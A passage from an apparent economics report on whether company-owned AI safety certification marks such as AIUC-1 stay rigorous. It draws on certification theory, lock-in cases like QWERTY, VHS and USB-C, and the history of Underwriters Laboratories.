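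*Coarse Grades*, by Harbaugh and Rasmusen, finds that even a certifier that wants only to inform the public may prefer broad grades to exact scores. A middling firm would rather stay away than have its exact score published, but it may apply if it can share a grade with better firms. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, typically keeps exact test results confidential. The pass-or-fail format of AIUC-1 and UL 3115 is therefore consistent with their owners hiding information for profit, but does not show that they are.

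### Developers that do not know their own quality

AI developers often don't know how unsafe their agents are. Kvist's claim that some agents fail up to a quarter of certain attacks in the first round suggests that test results surprise developers. This undermines Lizzeri's result, because a developer that doesn't know how unsafe its agent is reveals nothing by skipping the test. Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues (2020) note in *How to Sell Hard Information* that Lizzeri's certifier would earn nothing from sellers who don't know the quality of what they sell.

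Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues also found another way for a certifier to make money. Suppose buyers cannot see whether a developer took the test. A developer that buyers believe to be untested could take it secretly, advertise a good result and hide a bad one. If the fee is low enough, this is always worth trying. Buyers therefore begin to treat silence as a sign of a hidden failure, and the developer has to keep paying for tests to avoid suspicion. The most profitable test of this kind is deliberately noisy. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) has a related result, in which a certifier with very noisy reports can charge a high fee and still certify every firm. Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues conclude that a profitable certification industry is no evidence that its certificates help buyers or sellers.

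*Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, October 2026) partly reverses the conclusion about noise. In its model, the certifier can split its test into several reports that a seller can buy separately. In the paper's example, a landowner wants to sell to house builders, and the land is stable with probability three quarters. To put this in dollars, suppose the land is worth $100,000 if stable and nothing otherwise. If builders expect no report, they pay $75,000. The land has a three-quarters chance of getting a good report, which would raise the price by $25,000, so an engineer who wants to be sure of selling the report can charge just under $18,750.

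But suppose the land is unstable only if it has sinkholes and the soil is loose, and each problem occurs half the time. The engineer can sell a sinkhole report and a soil report for just under $12,500 each. If builders expect the owner to buy fewer than both reports, the owner gains by secretly buying another, and so ends up buying both. The engineer earns almost $25,000, and the builders learn whether the land is stable. Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel prove that the certifier earns more when it can divide its test more finely, and that in the limit buyers learn the product's exact value.

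This suggests that a monopolist might be more open if it sold many separate results instead of one mark. It is less clear how well this would work for AI safety. If the land were worthless unless it passed both checks, as it would be for a tall building, the engineer would gain nothing by selling the two reports separately. An AI agent that must resist manipulation, protect data and avoid wrongful payments is closer to this case. The paper proves that there is always some profitable way to divide the test, but that division may not match the categories buyers care about.

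### When sellers choose how safe to be

In the models so far, the seller cannot change its product's quality, but an AI developer can choose how much to spend on safety. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets the seller choose its quality after seeing the certifier's fee and disclosure rule. Without a certifier, buyers know that the seller gains nothing by spending on quality they cannot see. They therefore expect the lowest quality and offer nothing, and the seller produces the lowest quality.

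A certifier that revealed nothing would therefore earn nothing, because nobody would build anything worth certifying. It has to reveal enough about quality that better products sell for more. Albano and Lizzeri found that quality rises when a profit-seeking certifier enters this market, but stays below the level that sellers would choose if buyers could see quality for themselves. McClure (2015), in lecture slides that share the paper's title, explains that the certifier's fee rises with quality, so the seller keeps only part of the return on each improvement.

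An example with two kinds of developer makes it clearer why a certifier would want to discourage quality. Suppose reaching quality q costs half of all developers q²/200 and the other half q²/100, again in thousands of dollars. If buyers could see quality, the first kind would build agents of quality 100 and the second kind 50. The certifier cannot tell which kind a developer is, so it offers two certificates and lets developers choose.

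If the lower certificate requires quality 50, high-cost developers can pay a fee of 25 and break even. A low-cost developer could take that certificate too and keep 12.5, so the certifier can charge at most 37.5 for the higher certificate. It earns 31.25 per developer on average. If the certifier instead cuts the lower requirement to 33.3 and that fee to 22.2, a low-cost developer would keep only about 5.6 by taking the lower certificate. The fee for the higher one can then rise to 44.4, which raises average income to 33.3. Half the developers now build noticeably worse agents, only because a weaker lower certificate lets the certifier charge more for the higher one. A standard owner that sold basic and premium safety marks would have the same incentive.

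Still, 33.3 is much better than zero. For safety, the 2001 model is considerably more encouraging than Lizzeri's earlier one, and it fits AI better because developers do respond to tests by adding safeguards. It is also a reason to compare a company-owned mark both with having no mark and with what developers would do if buyers were well informed, since the mark could look good on the first comparison and poor on the second.

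### Why a monopolist might stay honest

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz 2004, journal version 2005) drops the assumption that the certifier never lies. In the model, a new seller arrives each period with a product of random quality. The certifier can test the product for a fee, or offer a top certificate without testing in return for a bribe. Buyers learn the true quality when they use the product, and after one false certificate they never trust the certifier again.

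Economists call it certifier capture when a certifier passes undeserving clients in return for fees or favours. The bribe can be further business instead of cash. Strausz mentions the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which allegedly received lucrative additional business from the energy company Enron after approving its false accounts. For an AI certifier, the bribe might be a large client's promise to renew for several years.

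The following is a simplified version of his condition, with a term added for lock-in. The certifier refuses a bribe b if

b ≤ s × δπ / (1 − δ)

Here π is the certifier's profit per period from honest work. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar due next period is worth to the certifier today, so a patient certifier has a δ close to 1. The fraction δπ/(1 − δ) is the present value of all future profits, and s is the share of its business that the certifier would lose if caught. When s is 1, the formula matches Strausz's condition, provided that b is the bribe's value to the certifier minus any cost of hiding it.

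Suppose the bribe is worth 50 and each period is a year.

| Certifier | Yearly profit (π) | Share lost if caught (s) | Lowest δ at which it stays honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two competitors | 5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Monopolist with locked-in clients | 10 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Monopolist whose clients would all leave | 10 | 1 | 0.83 |

A δ of 0.91 corresponds to investors who want a return of about 10 percent a year, and 0.83 to investors who want 20 percent. If a certifier's investors want 15 percent, only the monopolist that would lose everything refuses the bribe. In this example, lock-in that lets the certifier keep half its clients after a scandal removes the whole advantage of monopoly.

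The risk of going out of business also lowers δ. A start-up with a one-in-four chance of closing each year has a δ of at most 0.75, and at that value all three certifiers in the table would take the money. But a start-up may expect to earn far more in future than it does now, so it has much more to lose than its current profit suggests. AIUC is probably in this position.

Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can provide it more cheaply than several. Dividing the clients among several certifiers leaves each with less future income to keep it honest, but the bribe a single seller offers doesn't get any smaller. Strausz also concludes that if certifiers compete on price, buyers stop trusting any whose fee is too low to make honesty worthwhile, and one certifier ends up serving everybody.

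High fees can also help keep a certifier honest. With quality from 0 to 100 and free testing, an honest monopolist would prefer to charge 25, as in the earlier example. An uncertified product then sells for 25, so its maker would pay a bribe of up to 75 for a top certificate, and the certifier needs a δ of at least 0.857 to refuse. Raising the fee to about 29 loses some clients but lowers that threshold to 0.854, because uncertified products sell for more and their makers have less to gain from a bribe. The difference is tiny here, but it means that a fee above the usual monopoly price is not proof of abuse.

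The same reasoning explains why developers might want an outside certifier instead of describing their own products honestly. A firm that sells something new only once in ten periods has little reputation to lose, and in Strausz's model it would need a δ of 0.96 to stay honest. An outside certifier that serves ten such firms needs only 0.854. Self-certification also makes cheating easier because it requires no secret payment. Strausz's example is Sony Pictures, which invented favourable reviews of its own films and attributed them to a real newspaper.

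He argues that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that separated auditing from consulting after the Enron scandal, could make capture worse, because consulting fees are part of the future income that an auditor would lose if caught. The same argument would count against the rule in ISO/IEC 42006 that certifiers may not advise their clients, but it seems weak for AI certifiers. Enron allegedly rewarded Andersen with consulting work, and a certifier that has helped design a client's safeguards has a further reason not to find fault with them.

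### Sellers that shop among certifiers

Buyers can be misled even when certifiers are honest, if sellers can choose which results to show. Economists call this ratings shopping. Suppose each certifier wrongly passes one unsafe agent in five. If the developer of an unsafe agent tries two certifiers whose mistakes are independent, and shows buyers only the better result, its chance of a pass rises from 20 to 36 percent. With three certifiers, it rises to 49 percent.

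*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models this behaviour among credit rating agencies and also lets the agencies inflate their ratings. *Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), a survey of such models, explains the business practice behind it. An agency would charge a bond issuer one fee to say what rating to expect and a second fee to publish the rating if the issuer wished, so it earned more when the issuer liked the result. In the 2012 model, some naive investors pay more for a highly rated bond however unreliable the rating is, which makes inflation more profitable. A second agency can give investors more information, but it also gives issuers more opportunity to shop for ratings, so a monopoly may do better.

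According to Jeon and Lovo, shopping for ratings does more damage when products are complex, because honest raters disagree more and a seller has more results to choose from. AI agents are complex in this way. A purchasing department that only checks whether a supplier has some safety certificate behaves like a naive investor. Developers can't shop for an easier tester within AIUC-1, but they can choose between it and other companies' marks.

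Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, model a seller that picks its certifier in advance. Certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the seller. A strict certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval convinces more buyers. The seller therefore wants the friendliest certifier that buyers will still believe, and which one that is depends on what buyers thought of the product beforehand.

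Suppose buyers purchase an agent only if they think it is more likely than not to be safe. Two certifiers pass every safe agent, but the lenient one also passes 60 percent of unsafe agents, while the strict one passes 10 percent. If buyers consider a well-known developer's agent 45 percent likely to be safe, the lenient certifier's approval raises that to 58 percent, which is enough for them to buy. The developer would choose the lenient certifier because its agent has a 78 percent chance of passing there, compared with 51 percent at the strict one. If buyers consider an unknown developer's agent 20 percent likely to be safe, the lenient certifier's approval would raise that to only 29 percent. That developer has to use the strict certifier, whose approval raises the figure to 71 percent.

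If this carries over to AI, the developers with the best reputations, and probably the most users, would choose the least demanding tests. This may be harmless, since buyers may have good reasons to trust those developers. In their working paper *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, Lerner and Tirole even find cases in which regulating only part of the process makes society worse off. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole later found patterns among real standard-setting bodies that fit the model. But reputable developers can still make mistakes, and lenient certifiers would catch fewer of those mistakes.

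*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) compares certification paid for by the seller with certification paid for by the buyer and finds that the two serve different purposes. A seller uses certification as a signal, so the decision to apply is itself informative. Jeon and Lovo report that in an earlier version of this work, society is better off when the seller pays. However, that version assumes that the certifier always tells the truth, which critics of seller payment doubt.

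### Where the models disagree about monopoly

A monopoly certifier seems to hurt buyers in Lizzeri's model and help them in Strausz's. The results are compatible because Lizzeri assumes the certifier is honest and asks how much it reveals, while Strausz assumes it discloses everything and asks whether its reports are true. Together, the results suggest that a monopolist would apply an undemanding standard honestly. It would have little trouble resisting bribes, because almost every applicant would get the certificate without paying one.

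The disagreement over reputation is harder to resolve. Strausz's certifier has more to lose as its future income grows, so success keeps it honest. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) in which success can have the opposite effect. In that model, investors don't know whether a monopoly rating agency is committed to honesty or only seeking profit. A profit-seeking agency behaves well while it builds a reputation. But if ratings are its main source of income, it becomes lax once its reputation is strong enough, because a high rating from a trusted agency earns a high fee.

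In another surveyed model, by Frenkel (2011), a rating agency has one reputation among issuers and another among investors. Issuers know the quality of their own bonds and can tell when the agency is being generous, while investors find out much less. The agency can therefore become known as lenient among issuers but not among investors. AI developers would likewise know more than buyers, because they see how their own agents performed and what the certifier let pass.

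Which account of reputation fits AI depends largely on how easily buyers can trace a failure to a lax test. If a certified agent invents a refund policy that a basic test should have caught, buyers can blame the certifier, as in Strausz's model. If it fails in a way no one had foreseen, they will find it hard to tell bad luck from a lax test, and a respected certifier could probably keep its reputation through several such failures.

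Competitors may also fail to enter the market even where competition would help. Jeon and Lovo modelled a new rating agency that has to prove itself within a limited time. If it honestly gives a project a bad rating, investors don't fund the project and nobody learns whether the rating was right, so the agency gains no reputation from it. A new AI certifier would have the same problem, because an agent kept off the market can't cause the harm that would prove the certifier right. The established company could then keep its position without being especially good at testing. Jeon and Lovo reviewed all these models and concluded that theory gives no clear answer on whether more competition among rating agencies benefits society.

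### Where AI agents do not fit the assumptions

All of these models assume that quality is fixed by the time of the test. But AI developers keep changing their agents by switching to a new underlying model, connecting new tools or loosening a filter that annoys customers. In Albano and Lizzeri's model, the seller invests because the certifier will see the result, so it has a reason to invest only while the certifier is checking. Suppose a safeguard costs $2,000 a month to run and a developer knows the date of each quarterly retest. The developer could run the safeguard for one month in three and save $4,000 a quarter. Unannounced tests would make this riskier, but a yearly certificate without retests would hardly discourage developers from switching the safeguard off.

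Strausz's argument assumes that buyers discover every false certificate after one period, so it is weaker when harm is rare. Suppose a false certificate has only a one-in-ten chance of being discovered the following year, and otherwise never is. For the monopolist in the table that would lose all its clients, the expected penalty falls by nine tenths. It then refuses the bribe only if its δ is at least 0.98, which means its investors must accept a return of 2 percent. If the chance is one in a hundred, they must accept 0.2 percent. Few private investors are that patient, so reputation alone probably works much better against everyday failures, such as wrong refunds, than against disasters that might happen once in decades.

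The severity of a disaster doesn't make up for its rarity in deterring a certifier, because the certifier can lose no more than its assets and future profits. An accident that costs the public $10 billion deters it no more than one that costs $100 million, if either would put it out of business.

Harm to outsiders is an even more basic problem, because in these models quality means whatever buyers will pay for. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 10, saves the buyer 4 and saves other people 30. Society gains 24, but buyers will pay only 4 more for an agent with the safeguard, so requiring it leaves the developer with 6 less to spend on certification. A profit-maximising certifier therefore leaves the requirement out, whether it is a monopolist or has ten competitors.

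*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models AI providers directly and has the same limitation. A provider invests in safety because the firms that use its model bear safety-related costs and will pay more for a safer one. Competition among those firms generally increases the investment. Audits and fines also increase it, although they reduce the profits from adopting AI and might slow its spread. A fine can also cover harm to people outside the transaction. If the buyer in the example had to pay for all the damage its agent caused, it would pay up to 34 more for an agent with the safeguard, and the certifier would then gain by requiring it.

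## Lock-in and licensing in electronics

In models of a monopoly certifier, the certifier is already dominant. Economists have studied how a standard becomes dominant, and how long it stays dominant, mostly in electronics, where companies have owned standards for connectors, file formats and cassettes for decades. These are interface standards, which specify how products fit together, not how safe they are. Network effects and switching costs keep users attached to them. A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it or something compatible with it. A switching cost is whatever a user loses by changing, such as money, time or a skill that no longer applies.

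### Why buyers' expectations matter

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe several sources of network effects. A telephone is more useful when more people have one. The effect can also be indirect. Programmers write more software for a popular computer, and a popular car is easier to get repaired. They add in a footnote that buyers may also take a large market share as a sign of quality. The indirect effect applies to safety marks, though the direct effect seen in telephones does not. Sellers want the mark that most buyers accept, and buyers ask for the mark that most sellers hold. The point about quality probably applies too, since buyers may assume a mark is rigorous just because they recognize it.

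In their model, buyers pay more for a product that they expect many others to choose. If the products are incompatible, the price a firm can charge is

p = A + v(y) − z

A is the most any buyer would pay if nobody else used the product, v(y) is the extra value when buyers expect the firm to have y customers, and z is the total number of units all firms sell. Buyers' expectations must turn out to be correct.

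Suppose two firms sell identical products that cost nothing to make, and that A is 10, v(7) is 11 and v(12) is 14. If buyers expect each firm to have 7 customers, each sells 7 units at a price of 7 (10 + 11 − 14, where 14 is the two firms' total sales). If buyers instead expect the first firm to have 12 customers and the second to have none, the first sells 12 units at a price of 12 (10 + 14 − 12). The second can't attract buyers even at a price of zero, because its price would have to be −2 (10 + 0 − 12). The two cases differ only in what buyers expect. The AICPA's partnership with AIUC could therefore help make AIUC-1 dominant by persuading buyers that it will be, whatever its quality.

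Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would gain from it. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. A small firm can occasionally make its product compatible without the larger firm's help by building an adapter. In the 1960s, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's. The larger firm may then spend money to block the adapter, for example in court. A rival safety certifier could similarly accept the dominant certifier's test results and test only what was missing. The owner of the dominant safety mark could make this difficult by keeping detailed results confidential.

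### A stricter mark with few buyers

Suppose 100 companies buy AI agents. Ninety accept only agents with an old safety mark, and ten accept only agents with a stricter rival mark. A seller earns $1,000 from each buyer that accepts the old mark and $1,200 from each that accepts the stricter one, because those buyers pay extra for safety. The old mark costs the seller $20,000 a year and the stricter one costs $30,000.

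| What a seller does | Income from buyers | Cost of certificates | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old mark | $90,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Switches alone | $12,000 | $30,000 | −$18,000 |
| Holds both marks | $102,000 | $50,000 | $52,000 |
| Switches with all other sellers, and 90 buyers then accept the stricter mark | $108,000 | $30,000 | $78,000 |

Every seller would be $8,000 better off if they all switched to the stricter mark, but a seller that switches alone is $88,000 worse off. A buyer that switches alone also does badly, because hardly any sellers hold the stricter mark. A single seller gains from switching only once more than 50 buyers accept the stricter mark.

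The old mark's owner could therefore more than quadruple its fee, to almost $90,000, before sellers would rather leave the market. It could also keep the fee and test less thoroughly without losing clients, as long as buyers didn't notice.

The stricter rival's best chance is to get sellers to hold both marks. Its ten buyers are worth $12,000 to each seller, so a second certificate is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Once most sellers hold both, buyers can switch without losing suppliers. Until then, the rival has to charge well under half its normal fee, and it may not have investors willing to cover the loss.

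Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) shows that lock-in depends on what firms know about each other. Firms that know they have identical preferences all move to the better standard, but firms that are unsure what the others want may all stay where they are. A public commitment by a few large buyers could therefore matter more than a better test.

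Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, consider a gradual move to a new standard. Early switchers bear most of the burden of being temporarily incompatible with everyone else, so the move may never begin. But it can also happen too readily, because people who switch ignore the losses of those they leave behind on the old standard. They also found that a temporary price cut can keep a competitor out permanently. In the example, the old mark's owner could cut its fee while the rival was trying to get established, then raise it again after the rival gave up.

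### Whether markets keep inferior standards

The best-known supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) reports that Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged his typewriter's keys to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Other designs soon avoided jamming, and some had a main row of ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. But touch typing, which appeared late in that decade, was adapted to QWERTY from the beginning. Offices bought QWERTY machines because most typists knew the layout, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout, so between 1895 and 1905 the main rival manufacturers began offering QWERTY too.

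David concluded that competition had standardised the industry prematurely on "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which appeared to show that retraining typists on a keyboard August Dvorak had patented would pay for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The most favourable evidence for Dvorak's rival keyboard came from a Navy study, which they describe in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard improved by 75 percent, compared with 28 percent for eighteen typists given further training on QWERTY. But the Navy measured the two groups differently, which cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, had conducted the experiment himself, according to Earle Strong,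 a professor who later tested the keyboards for the US government.

Strong retrained ten government typists on Dvorak's keyboard. They needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed, and then improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY. This is fairly strong evidence against paying to retrain experienced typists, but a study with ten people in each group can't settle which layout is better for a beginner. Kay (2013) later argued in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY and its French and German relatives were efficient adaptations to the problems of their time.

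Videotape is an even weaker example of lock-in. Brian Arthur, an economist who developed much of the theory, wrote that VHS and Betamax started at about the same time and that luck helped VHS win. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, give a different chronology. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA launched a VHS machine that could record for four hours, twice as long as the improved Betamax. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by mid-1979 it was ahead by more than two to one. Five years later, every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Consumer Reports preferred the VHS picture in two reviews and the Betamax picture in one, and saw no difference in a fourth.

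Sony's head start did not protect it from VHS. But most households did not yet own a video recorder or tapes, so they could choose VHS without having to switch. They could also easily see its advantage, because a four-hour tape, unlike a two-hour one, holds a whole football game. A stricter safety test offers buyers no benefit that is as easy to see.

Liebowitz and Margolis agree that small early events can have lasting effects, but they count the result as a market failure only if someone could have known about a better alternative and reached it at an acceptable cost. David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997) that their classification was of limited use and misleading for policy. Their test is demanding because it treats an inferior standard as efficient whenever coordinating a switch to a better one would cost more than the switch is worth. That is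 reasonable for deciding whether to intervene, but people would still be stuck with the inferior standard.

Laboratory experiments avoid the arguments about keyboards because the experimenter decides which option is better. HKUST (2010) describes an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in which the market always went to the superior platform. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with students in Norway. Four players, two of each type, all had to use one platform for the first five rounds, then could choose between two platforms in each of the next ten. Players earned more on a platform with more players of the other type and fewer of their own.

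With the original payoffs, players mostly chose the better platform, and its share soon stayed above 80 percent. The researchers then raised one payoff from 13 to 24. A player earned it only by using the inferior platform with both players of the other type and without the other player of their own type. Nobody could earn it if everyone chose the same platform, so in theory the change shouldn't have affected where the market settled. But the better platform's share fell below 30 percent in the last ten rounds. Heggedal and Helland also found that when the inferior platform began with a monopoly, players were less likely to coordinate on the better one later. Lock-in is therefore possible even when people can see which option is better, but fairly small details of the payoffs determine whether it happens.

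### Whether an owner can break lock-in

Private ownership can help a better standard replace a worse one. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with 100 firms choosing between two towns, one better for the first arrivals and the other better once many firms have come. A landowner who held all of the first town could profitably spend up to 1,450 to attract firms, while an owner of all of the second could spend up to 2,090. The second owner can outbid the first because the second town will eventually produce more rent. Likewise, a company that owns a better standard can pay early users to adopt it and recover the money later. Nobody has the same incentive to do this for a standard without an owner.

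In the example of the two safety marks, compensating a seller that switches alone costs $88,000 in the first year. The stricter mark's owner could later collect at most another $8,000 a year from each seller, so it would need 11 years to recover the cost of paying every seller. But if paying one seller in twenty were enough to get all the others and their buyers to switch, the owner would recover its money in about seven months.

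This works less well for a mark that mainly protects outsiders, because its owner can't charge them for the benefit. The old mark's owner could then outbid the stricter mark's owner, even if the stricter mark were much better for society.

### Owners that kept control

Apple put its Lightning connector on iPhones from 2012. Companies that wanted to make approved cables and accessories had to join its licensing programme and buy parts containing an authentication chip. Press reports in 2014 put the fee at about $4 per connector, but Apple has not published its total earnings from the programme. Other manufacturers could try to copy the chip, but the phone might then display a warning that the accessory was not supported. The restriction helped users somewhat by discouraging badly made cables, and Lightning was also smaller and easier to plug in than the USB connectors of the time. But households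 with other devices needed extra cables.

In 2009 Apple and other phone makers signed a voluntary agreement with the European Commission to use a common charger. It allowed adapters, so Apple could comply without changing its phones. A 2022 EU law then required USB-C on new phones sold from the end of December 2024. Apple argued that a compulsory connector would hold back innovation, but it switched worldwide with the iPhone 15 in September 2023. The law solved the coordination problem by making every manufacturer move at once. But a company with a better connector now has to persuade the Commission to change the rules before it can replace USB-C on phones in Europe.

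*Cross-Product Compatibility, Lock-In, and Market Power* (Lidany, 2025) estimates from an experiment that people would pay an extra 9 percent of a smartphone's retail price for compatibility with their laptop, or $72 on an $800 phone. That is enough to influence many purchases, but buyers could still choose an incompatible phone if it were clearly better.

HDMI, the usual connection between computers and televisions, belongs to a group of companies. Manufacturers pay an annual fee and a royalty of 15 cents per device, which falls to 5 cents if they display the HDMI logo, so they have a reason to advertise the standard. AMD, which makes graphics chips, wrote code to support HDMI 2.1 in its driver for the Linux operating system. The driver is open source, so anyone can read the code, but the HDMI 2.1 specification is confidential. In February 2024 an AMD engineer announced that the HDMI Forum,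 the consortium that controls the specification, had rejected AMD's proposal to release the code.

Linux users with AMD graphics therefore could not use some of the highest combinations of resolution and refresh rate over HDMI, even though their hardware supported them. They could use DisplayPort, a competing connection, but few televisions have it. The refusal shows that a consortium that shares ownership of a standard can turn away a large manufacturer, just as a single owner can.

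### Owners that gave up control

Adobe launched its PDF format in 1993, published the specification and let other companies write PDF software without paying royalties. It earned money from its own programs for creating and editing PDFs. In 2007 it offered the format to ISO, which published it as ISO 32000 the following year. Governments were beginning to prefer formats that no single company controlled, and Microsoft had introduced a competing one, so Adobe probably had more to gain from reassuring customers than from keeping control of the specification. Its document business still brought in more than $3 billion in its 2024 financial year.

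Tesla's charging connector was much more closed. For about a decade, Tesla's fast chargers in North America served almost only its own cars, which helped it sell them. Drivers of other electric cars relied on other networks, which were often smaller and less reliable. In November 2022, Tesla published the connector's design and invited other companies to use it. The US government was preparing to spend billions of dollars on public chargers, and its rules required a different connector, so Tesla would have lost subsidies and perhaps its market position if it had stayed closed. Ford and General Motors agreed to adopt the design in 2023, and the engineering association SAE published it as J3400 that December. Tesla gave up exclusive use of the connector but kept its chargers, and could now sell electricity to its competitors' customers.

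Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools and data, in November 2024. Anyone could use it for free. Anthropic benefited indirectly, because every tool that supported the protocol could work with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol within months, and in December 2025 Anthropic transferred it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Competitors are reluctant to depend on a protocol that one of them can change alone, and the transfer removed much of that worry.

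All three companies could give up control without losing their main source of income. Adobe sold software, Tesla sold cars and charging, and Anthropic sold access to its models, and wider adoption of each standard made those products more useful. NVIDIA is in a similar position with its Halos mark, since it earns far more from chips than from inspections. AIUC, however, would lose much of what it sells if it gave up the mark, the tests and the right to approve auditors. These histories are therefore weak evidence that a company whose main business is certification would also give up control.

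### How quickly owners and committees make changes

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways for products to become compatible: companies can each choose for themselves, negotiate in a committee, follow a leader or use converters. A leader can act without waiting for agreement. Adobe released eight versions of PDF between 1993 and 2006, about one every two years. After ISO took over, the next major version did not appear until 2017. The format had matured by then and needed fewer changes, so committee procedure explains only part of the gap. Anthropic revised the Model Context Protocol three times in its first year, a pace closer to AIUC-1's quarterly revisions.

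Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) studied why the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, slowed down between 1993 and 2003. He linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would profit as the internet became commercial. Each additional percentage point of participants from private companies was associated with five to eight more days of work on a standard. Their share grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, which corresponds to about seven extra months for a typical standard. This correlation may not be causal, because companies may have been drawn to standards that were already harder to write. Other engineers also cited the slower standards more often, so some of the extra time may have gone into more important or better work.

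A committee can work quickly if its members already agree. SAE published the first version of J3400 about six months after announcing the project, because Tesla had a working design and large carmakers had committed to it. Committees take much longer when each company would profit from a different version. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model this as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out until the other gives up. The side with the better proposal may be willing to wait longer, so delay makes that proposal more likely to win. But if delay is harmful enough, choosing a proposal at random immediately can be better.

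If attackers discover a new way to take over AI agents, a company that revises its safety standard within three months can require a defence a year earlier than a committee that needs 15 months. But the company could loosen its standard just as quickly, whereas a committee would give opponents more time to notice and object. The company could keep much of the benefit of speed by adding emergency requirements immediately but announcing any relaxation several months in advance.

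### What a safety rule does not share with a plug

Buyers can tell when a cable doesn't fit, so if the owner of a connector standard relaxed its dimensions, customers would soon complain, and manufacturers would have to follow the old dimensions or lose sales. If the owner of a safety standard drops a difficult test, certified products still work, more sellers pass, and buyers may not notice for years. The market pressure that helped VHS overtake Betamax is much weaker for safety standards, because it depends on users being able to see which product is better.

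In one respect, a safety mark should be easier to replace than a phone connector. A phone maker has to redesign its hardware to change connectors, while a buyer can accept a second safety mark by editing a procurement form. Sellers can also hold two certificates, although they have to pay for both. Lock-in to a safety mark therefore comes mainly from habit, fees and uncertainty about which other marks are acceptable. Large buyers could reduce it considerably by publishing a list of equivalent marks, provided someone had checked that they were equivalent.

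Even an interface standard can include safety requirements that users wouldn't notice were missing. The first version of the Model Context Protocol had no standard way for a remote server to check what a connecting program was authorised to do. Many developers still used it to connect their models to tools. Compatibility alone would not have exposed the gap, because a connection can work while giving the wrong program access to private data. Anthropic added an authorisation framework in March 2025.

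## The record of Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has tested electrical products since 1894, and for much of the twentieth century American manufacturers could hardly sell such products without its mark. It is the longest-running example of a privately run safety mark in electronics. But UL was a nonprofit during most of its near-monopoly, and outside shareholders could not buy into its certification business until 2024. Its history is therefore better evidence of how dominance affects a certifier than of how the profit motive does.

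### From fire insurers to building codes

William Henry Merrill Jr. founded the Underwriters Electrical Bureau in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire insurers. According to a share prospectus from UL Solutions (2024), the laboratory became a nonprofit corporation in 1901 and published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. Insurers paid for fire damage, so they wanted tests that identified dangerous equipment, even if manufacturers disliked the results.

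UL's mark spread mainly through electrical codes. American cities and states adopt the National Electrical Code, a model code from the National Fire Protection Association, and their inspectors decide which equipment to approve. Inspectors can't test every switch in a building, so most accept equipment that a trusted laboratory has "listed", meaning the laboratory tested the product and added it to a published directory. An electrician who installed unlisted equipment risked failing an inspection, so wholesalers had a reason not to stock it.

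UL could therefore become dominant without most householders knowing what its tests involved. UL Solutions tells investors that state and local governments, acting through model codes, still drive much of the demand for certifying lighting, heating and electrical products. Large retailers add to that demand by requiring certificates from their suppliers.

### Two names in federal rules

Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970. Its early rules required independent testing of certain equipment and named two laboratories, UL and Factory Mutual, which also had its roots in fire insurance. OSHA later listed 23 provisions containing the names in the Federal Register (1988). Ten of these also used the broader term "nationally recognized testing laboratory". The other thirteen just named one or both laboratories, for example in a rule on fire extinguishers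 for vehicles that carry explosives.

Leonard Frier, who founded the Baltimore testing company MET in 1959, decided in 1970 to compete with UL. Some OSHA rules allowed approval by a laboratory "such as" UL, but OSHA offered no way for a company to show that it qualified. The agency adopted an accreditation procedure in 1973 but never used it. MET applied in May 1974, and a month later OSHA proposed to revoke the procedure.

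Compliance Engineering Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) recounts what followed, largely from Frier's side. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, complained to OSHA in 1976 and again a year later. OSHA promised a solution within months but did not produce one. MET sued in 1982, and in the settlement of April 1983 OSHA agreed to remove the two names and create a workable way to recognise other laboratories. In a January 1984 analysis, OSHA conceded that it had established an "OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly", and added that this might really be a monopoly, since some equipment was tested by only one of the two laboratories.

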